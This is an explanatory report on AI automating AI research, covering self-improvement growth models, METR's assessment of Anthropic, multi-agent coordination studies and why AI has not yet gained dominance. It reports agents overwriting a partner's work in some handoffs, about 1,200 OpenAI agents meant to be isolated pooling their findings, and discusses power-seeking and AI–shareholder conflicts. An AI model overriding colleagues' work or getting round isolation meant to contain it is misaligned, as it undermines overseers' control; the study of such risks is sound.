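Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs, including those that train and run AI models (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). As in FunSearch, a language model (here Gemini) proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent on average, which cut total training time by 1 percent. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

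Gemini helped speed up the training of Gemini, which makes this a complete feedback loop, but the direct gain was small. Cutting 1 percent from a 100-day training run saves one day, and the improved model arrives only after months of other work. AlphaEvolve may have saved more in engineers' time, because it took days to do optimization that had taken them months.

AI now does much more of this work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

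### Building a successor

No documented system has built a better frontier model by itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Agents are strongest at writing the code for experiments. There is less evidence that they can choose what to investigate, though in one test AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks.

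Large training runs are especially hard to automate because people often have to spot problems and intervene during the run. A mistake can also waste months and a lot of money, whereas a bad edit to an agent's tools results in one failed test. Chan and colleagues add that as agents produce more code and experiments, people may have trouble reviewing it all and may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.

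When a model helps build a successor, the gains in capability go to the successor, not to the original model. The successor can then help build another.

### When does progress speed itself up?

Economists describe this loop with an equation for how fast software improves:

growth rate of *A* = *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

*A* is the level of AI software. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work of a given quality. *R* is research effort, and *β* measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. A constant that sets the units is left out.

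The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if *λ* is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if *λ* is 0.5, because some of them try the same ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes". Copies of one model may have a lower *λ* than human researchers because they tend to have similar ideas, though a shared record of what they have tried would reduce the duplication.

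Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling *A* then doubles the research those chips can do, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

growth rate of *A* = *A*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> = *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>

If *λ*/*β* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If the ratio is below 1, each improvement still helps with the next, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty, and progress slows.

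The ratio can be estimated from the past. When software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tom Davidson, by then at the research group Forethought, and Tom Houlden put the ratio at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The range matters more than the central estimate, as a calculation with *λ* set at 0.6 shows:

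| *λ*/*β* | Time for each doubling of *A*, compared with the one before | Pace after ten doublings, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87 percent longer | 1/500 |
| 0.8 | 11 percent longer | about 1/3 |
| 1.2 | 7 percent shorter | 2 times |
| 3.6 | 26 percent shorter | 20 times |

At Forethought's central estimate, software has to become a thousand times better before progress is twice as fast as at the start. But progress could already be fast at the start, because replacing a few thousand researchers with a huge number of AI copies would immediately and greatly increase *R*. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 percent chance that full automation would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time.

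The calculation assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the period before AI reaches that point, when better software lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, those that still need people limit overall progress until AI can do them too.

### Experiments need chips

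Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. How far this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. With *L* for thinking, *K* for the compute available for experiments, and equal weight on each, a standard formula is:

*R* = (½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

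Suppose *L* and *K* both start at 1 and only *L* grows:

| *σ* | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

When *σ* is below 1, the supply of chips limits how far more thinking can raise research effort. Even a million brilliant copies would mostly be waiting to use the chips. If *σ* is 0.5, for example, research effort can never more than double.

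In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated *σ* from AI companies' spending on compute and researchers. Their baseline model suggests the two are strong substitutes, in which case a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the feedback loop. Their second model accounts for the rising cost of experiments near the size of the largest models, and gives a *σ* of about zero. They warn that they had little data, especially on research compute and wages, so their results don't settle which model is right.

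The disagreement is largely about how big an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software lets them run more tests on the same chips. Better software helps much less if methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, because researchers then have to test near full size, and full size keeps growing.

Chips limit progress in other ways too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers need compute to run AI researchers and train the next model, as well as for experiments. Progress could also slow if developers lack training data, or people to do the parts of the research that agents can't.

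### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has published the most detailed outside evidence on whether the loop has started. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

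They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and easily judged results. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
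|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

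METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

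Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because publishing it might help other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted that analysis too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

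METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it depends on companies for access, and Anthropic gave it free tokens. Anthropic also offered one team member a job during the process, which the member declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

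Anthropic's public estimate had been lower. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

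### Was it AI, or a late start?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its speed also doubled.

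Epoch AI found signs on several measures that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which is good evidence that a new training method can speed up progress. A new training method would also help explain the figure of 1.4, since OpenAI's models were already improving quickly in the earlier period. This explanation is consistent with METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. The two accounts differ over what has kept progress fast since then, and readers can't see that part of METR's case.

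### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of the researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Part of the growth in ability comes from more training compute, which AI researchers don't speed up. If better algorithms provide half of the growth, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise about ninefold, the square of the threefold speed-up.

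Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 by now, because researchers have already found the easiest ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

In July, Kwa made a much lower estimate from the eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. With labour at 55 percent of research input and compute at 45 percent, the overall pace rises by:

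2.8<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.8

Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up for researchers is slightly lower, at 2.5 times, partly because AI may help less with the most important code. AI-written code may also be longer than necessary. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task. Correcting for that would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the researchers' speed-up to about 2 times.

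Kwa's estimate is several months older than Cotra's and doesn't separate training compute in the same way, and both calculations depend on shares that nobody has measured well. But both imply that Anthropic's researchers get substantially more done, which is some evidence against the view that thinking and experiments can't replace each other at all. That evidence covers only a modest increase in labour, though, and a shortage of chips could become much more serious if labour grew a hundredfold.

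Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling of the pace doesn't show that *λ*/*β* is above 1, because AI could raise the pace just once by taking over a share of the work. Cotra points out that even holding the new pace requires more and more help from AI, since improvements keep getting harder to find. The next year or two of data will therefore be more informative than the first doubling.

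### Google's steady line

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

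A few weeks later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports his comments, from an interview published on 29 November. The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

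The two statements can both be true. In the equation, research effort has to keep growing to hold the pace steady, because *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> falls as software improves. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort at Google without making progress faster. Google may also have sped up since October, but Kavukcuoglu gave no figure to show it.

Real research may also be harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time inside companies with the length predicted from benchmark scores. The predictions are 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. Anthropic's doubling also mostly measures benchmark performance, so its models' usefulness for less well-defined research may have grown more slowly.

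## Putting the advantages together on one stock of chips

A developer can use chips to run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, let each copy think longer, or train a better model. A chip used for one of these isn't available for the others. A million copies that each run eight times faster and think ten times as much therefore need far more chips than a million copies without those changes. How much a fixed stock of chips can achieve depends on the job and on how well the copies work together.

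### One stock, three uses

Suppose a company's chips can run 4,800 copies of GPT-6 Astra at 80 tokens a second each, a plausible speed for the Standard tier. The Ultrafast tier is up to 8 times as fast and costs 6 times as much per token. If the prices reflect how much chip time a token takes, the same chips produce only a sixth as many tokens on Ultrafast. Each copy also generates tokens 8 times as fast, so the chips can run only 100 copies, 1/48 as many as on Standard.

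The company could instead keep all 4,800 copies at the ordinary speed and let each think ten times as long about every task. Suppose a task normally takes an hour, or 288,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second, and that a copy gets it right 95 percent of the time, or 99.5 percent with ten times the thinking. These success rates are invented for the example.

| Use of the chips | Copies | Separate tasks per hour | Time for 100 tasks that must be done in order | Chance that one copy gets all 100 right |
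|---|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | 4,800 | 4,800 | 100 hours | 0.6 percent |
| Faster copies | 100 | 800 | 12.5 hours | 0.6 percent |
| Longer thought | 4,800 | 480 | 1,000 hours | 61 percent |

Many ordinary copies are best for separate tasks. When steps depend on one another, fast copies are best if a test can check each step, because a fast copy can redo a failed step in seven and a half minutes. If errors stay hidden until the end, it may be worth waiting for a copy that thinks longer, since an ordinary copy will almost always make a mistake somewhere.

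The choice changes again if the final result can be tested reliably. All 4,800 ordinary copies could try the whole chain, and about 28 would get it right if their errors were independent. If the copies share errors, they could all fail.

Combining the options uses up the chips quickly. Fast copies that also thought ten times as long would finish only 80 separate tasks an hour, one sixtieth as many as the ordinary copies.

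Training takes chips away from all three uses and gives nothing back until it is finished. Epoch AI's formula, in which output is proportional to *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>, gives a rough idea of how much to spend on it. If a developer puts a share *s* of its compute into training and the rest into inference, then:

output ∝ (1 − *s*) × *s*<sup>*c*</sup>

This is highest when *s* = *c*/(1 + *c*), so the best share for training is a half if *c* is 1 and a third if *c* is 0.5. With *c* at 1, a developer that put only a tenth into training would get 36 percent of the highest possible output. These results apply over the long run, and a company with a deadline next week would do better to stop training and run more copies.

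### Patel's automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company that has all these advantages and uses AI for every job, including management. Patel expects such firms to copy, merge, scale and select their workers, but is still only 25 percent sure of this picture.

A firm could copy talented individuals and whole teams that had worked well together. Copies of its chief executive could review every code change and answer every customer. Patel uses Google's Sundar Pichai as the example and suggests that copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and then merge what they had learned back into itself by using summaries, directly exchanging the numbers inside the network, or editing the weights.

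The firm would scale up whichever roles were most valuable. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on inference for the chief executive alone, for example to simulate how regulators would react to a takeover. At GPT-6 Astra's Standard price of $50 per million tokens, that would buy 2,000 trillion tokens, more than three months of OpenAI's estimated output in 2025. Patel accepts that compute would be the limiting factor, so the firm would have to choose between more simulations and more engineers.

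The argument about selection comes from Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. He answered that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. An AI firm could copy itself, and profits and losses would determine which versions spread. Such firms might grow very large because co-ordinating work internally would be so cheap. But Patel doubts that one firm would necessarily absorb the whole economy, since a company's internal plans can drift from reality without a market to test them.

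This picture depends on the copies working together almost perfectly. Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" and no employees pursuing their own aims at the firm's expense. But he expects a worse conflict of interest between the AI workers, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

### Two copies, one program

Copies of today's models often miscommunicate. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as a single agent that added both features. Sending messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises, and misjudged what their partners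 were doing.

Newer models have similar trouble. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests. Some pairs called for conflicting edits to the same code. For example, one request might be to sort a list ignoring capitalization, and the other to add an option to reverse its order. A single piece of code can do both, but two separate rewrites of the same line can't simply be combined. In other pairs, the two pieces of code had to agree on an interface, such as the format of the data one passes to the other.

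| Arrangement | Success, clashing edits | Success, shared interface | Token cost on clashing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 percent | 86 percent | 1.0 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 percent | 57 percent | 1.2 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20 percent | 63 percent | 1.4 |
| The same, and each also sees the other's request | 56 percent | 83 percent | 2.7 |
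| Two agents, one after the other | 54 percent | 77 percent | 1.2 |

The best messaging method reached 32 percent on clashing edits and 77 percent on shared interfaces. Pairs of agents did nearly as well as a single agent once each could read the other's request word for word, so most of the loss came from not finding out in time what the other was trying to do. Some pairs agreed on a good design and still failed because each left merging the code to the other. Six other combinations of models and agent software showed the same gap on clashing edits, so the problem isn't limited to Claude.

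Identical weights don't prevent this, because the copies have read different things. One copy can load another's saved working memory exactly, but it then becomes a duplicate of that copy, without its own earlier experience. To learn everything that 99 other copies have learned, it would have to read all they had built up. If each of 100 copies had built up 100,000 tokens, a full exchange would mean reading 990 million tokens, which would cost almost $3,000 at Kimi K3's price. Exchanging internal numbers instead of text, as Patel imagines, might lose less of the meaning, but each copy would still need compute to use what it received.

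The evidence on conflicts of interest is less direct. When Mediratta and colleagues had agents take turns, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 15 percent of handoffs when it saw only the current code and in 30 percent when it could also see the edit history. In the transcripts, agents often appeared to compare their partner's edits with their own instructions, take the edits for mistakes and replace them. The first request succeeded in 37 percent of runs with overwriting, compared with 73 percent of runs without it.

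These copies worked at cross purposes because they had different instructions. The copies in Patel's firm would all serve one company, which should remove some of the conflict. But any large company has to divide up its work, and a copy that knows its own assignment best could still damage work assigned to others.

### Where teams gain and where they lose

A team does best when its members rarely need to consult one another. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a design in which a lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to subagents, which work separately and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. One task was to list the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The team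 divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more compute. A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance, so some of the team's 90 percent gain may have come from using more tokens.

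The time saved is easier to credit to subagents working together. In *Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement that running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and subagents sometimes distracted one another with constant updates.

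In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving teams and single agents the same overall budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. The four team designs ranged from agents that never communicated to a group with a leader and direct contact between members.

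| Work | One agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 percent | +81 percent | +57 percent |
| Web research | 31.8 percent | +9 percent | −35 percent |
| Office tasks | 62.9 percent | +6 percent | −11 percent |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 percent | +2 percent | −19 percent |
| Software repair | 52.2 percent | −2 percent | −15 percent |
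| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 percent | −39 percent | −70 percent |

The changes are relative to the single agent's rate, so the best finance team succeeded 63.1 percent of the time. Its members could study news, company filings and business operations separately before a leader combined the results. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three turns. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, then spent much of its budget on messages, even though any agent could have checked both immediately.

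Teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average across all tasks and designs, and they took 58 to 515 percent more turns of reasoning. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. Teams also tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Newer models pass that mark on more tasks, so the tasks that benefit from a team may increasingly be the hardest ones. The software and command-line results are the least certain because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

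### Handing work to a fresh copy

Studies from 2026 also find little benefit from teams with equal budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. With the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use its context (the text in front of it) was seriously impaired. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, a worker and a checker scored only 1.5 percentage points above one agent, a difference that could easily be chance. In another comparison, the team tied with the single agent despite having two to three times the compute.

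An agent that reads a colleague's notes may do better than one that reads all the material, because most models use long texts less well than short ones. Sceptics can cite a theorem that a summary can't contain more information about a problem than the material it summarizes. But the theorem implies that reading everything is at least as good only for an agent that uses long texts as well as short ones.

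Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the trade-off. An agent that carries on alone makes more errors as its context fills up, while a fresh copy starts with a short context but may miss something the summary left out. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The chance of getting a step right is *e*<sup>−*g*</sup>, where *g* depends on the number of tokens in the context, *c*:

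*g* = 0.002 + 0.000005 × *c*

The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. Each handoff adds 0.02 to the total of *g* and gives the next copy a 300-token summary to read. With a fresh copy after every five transactions, the chance of getting the whole ledger right is:

| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh copy every five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84 percent | 85 percent |
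| 20 | 57 percent | 71 percent |
| 100 | 0.002 percent | 16 percent |

Anchan and Sen chose these values to be plausible. They then measured the actual values for one model on a ledger task and predicted that handoffs would become worthwhile at about 10 steps. Handoffs did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested. This makes copying useful even for dependent steps, but it doesn't make the work faster, because only one copy works at a time.

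Agents' performance depends heavily on how people divide the work among them. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison in which six automated systems for organizing agents almost always did worse than sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common. On one task that required a lot of reading, a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automated systems failed.

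Larger teams also need more co-ordination. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents built web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in groups of about eight and rose in larger groups. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams to networks of computers, which have long had the same problems. For example, machines make conflicting changes to shared data or sit idle until the slowest one finishes.

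### Thousands of agents

Most of these experiments used fewer than ten agents. But in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated pooled their findings and reached results that single agents probably couldn't have, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

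Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September a group of 10,000 OpenAI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They showed that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

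According to the company's figures, quoted by Willison, the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they probably did most of their work separately. The tokens would have cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's Standard price, but the agents ran on a more capable internal model whose costs OpenAI hasn't published.

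A single copy writing 750 tokens a second would need five and a half years to produce as much text. The result shows that a huge group can make progress on a hard problem in days. But nobody has reported what one agent, or a group that couldn't exchange messages, would have achieved with the same model and budget, so we don't know how much of the progress came from working together. The problem also suited a large group because software could check the proof, which took another 17 hours.

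## Why these features have not yet brought dominance

AI systems already run in huge numbers of copies, write faster than people can think, and start with knowledge from more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. Yet people own them, choose their tasks and can switch them off.

Older computers and programs show that neither speed nor copying is enough by itself to bring dominance. In 1946 the ENIAC computer could do about 5,000 additions a second, but its operators decided what it should add. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread faster than any language model. In January 2003 the worm Slammer, only 376 bytes long, doubled in number about every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. It clogged networks around the world, but it could only copy itself, and engineers stopped it by blocking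 its traffic and fixing the flaw it used.

Today's models can do far more than add or spread. At least five things could still be holding them back, and each would lead us to expect something different:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Missing or unreliable abilities | Agents fail at much of the work people give them, and take over more of it as their success rates rise |
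| Weak learning on the job | Agents do well on self-contained tasks and badly where months of experience matter |
| Scarce chips | AI already runs the organizations that have the most chips |
| Human permission and physical work | The same models do far more where people hand more over to them |
| Systems that mostly don't seek power | Capable agents leave most chances to gain control unused |

### Uneven and unreliable abilities

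Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call frontier models "jagged", because they do expert-level work on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. OpenAI measured this among its own researchers in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results:

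| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Work that takes a person two to four hours | 23 percent (March) | 46 percent (October) |
| Work that takes a person four to eight hours | 13 percent (March) | 35 percent (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79 percent (August to October) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25 percent (August to October) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the increases don't measure ability alone. If the tasks are now harder, the figures understate how much the agents have improved.

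One weak skill can make an AI agent fail a whole job. *On Jaggedness*, an essay on the economics of uneven AI, uses the "O-ring" model, in which a job succeeds only if every step does. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a job consisted of monitoring a training run, which an agent does successfully 79 percent of the time, and writing serving code, which it does successfully 25 percent of the time. If failures were independent, the agent would complete the job about 20 percent of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 25 percent, while doubling the success rate on serving code would raise it to about 40 percent.

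Long projects have many steps. An agent that succeeds at 46 percent of tasks would get ten in a row right about once in 2,400 attempts. It would need a 93 percent success rate to have an even chance. People catch and repair many failures, so an agent can be very useful to a researcher without being able to run the project.

The essay also predicts that companies will rearrange work around what AI does well, by making jobs less messy and easier to divide. AI could then take over a lot of work while still failing at some tasks people find easy.

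Outside tests had similar results. In June, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it also chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks weren't hard enough to find the model's limits, though, so METR also relied on trends from earlier models and some information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

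The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

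| System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 percent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1 percent |

The Decoder gives the figures for the individual models, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, dates the top score to July 2026. Some of the gain came from better software around the models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Even so, the best system failed on about five projects in six. A much higher score would not show that AI could do a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that tasks of this kind are well defined and fairly self-contained, while most professions involve a lot of work that isn't.

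### Weak learning on the job

A new employee who starts slowly usually improves over the first year, but an AI agent's weights stay the same until its developer releases an update, so until then it improves mainly through the notes it keeps. On the Continual Learning Exam, the best system finished fewer than a quarter of the multi-stage professional tasks.

However, weak learning explains little of the agents' failure on the Remote Labor Index. The freelancers whose work set the standard had no long experience with the client either, yet agents usually failed to match them. The agents lacked the skill to do the projects well.

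OpenAI's figures don't show a steep decline in agents' success as tasks lengthen within a single day either. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, an agent that completed 46 percent of the shorter ones would complete about 21 percent of the longer ones. OpenAI's estimate for the longer band is 35 percent, though researchers may choose easier long tasks for their agents, which could raise that figure.

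Weak learning probably matters more over months, when a worker needs to know which colleague to ask and which earlier attempts failed. Users can partly make up for it by writing those things down. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that 26.6 percent of people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, use "skills", which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. A person still has to notice what is worth writing down, or at least approve what the agent writes.

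### Scarce chips

Intensive use of agents is expensive. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62 percent from September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At 250 working days a year, that comes to $600,000 and $5.75 million. These are list prices, not OpenAI's own costs, but few other employers could afford to give every worker that much.

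Chips do not seem to be the main obstacle. OpenAI has far more of them than most companies, but AI does not yet run it, and agents there still need help with more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. In a survey in the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its staff to keep their frontier coding agents. Researchers therefore value the agents highly, but if they thought agents could do everything, they would presumably give up nearly all the staff.

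Chips limit how much the agents' work can achieve. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives labour and research compute the same weights as Kwa did, 55 and 45 percent. If AI multiplied research labour by ten and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast (10<sup>0.55</sup>). With ten times the compute as well, it would be ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute. If Anthropic did so, AI would account for less than half of its recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent. This depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, but it is a good reason to expect that AI labour alone won't transform research.

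A shortage of chips helps explain why AI spreads slowly, but not why the copies already running have so little power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of seven million workers on the tasks its model could do. Seven million workers who were dependable at every task would be very powerful.

### Permission and physical work

People still decide what the agents are for. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its staff set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Most other organizations have handed over much less to AI.

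About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Individual workers use AI more widely, but often infrequently. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

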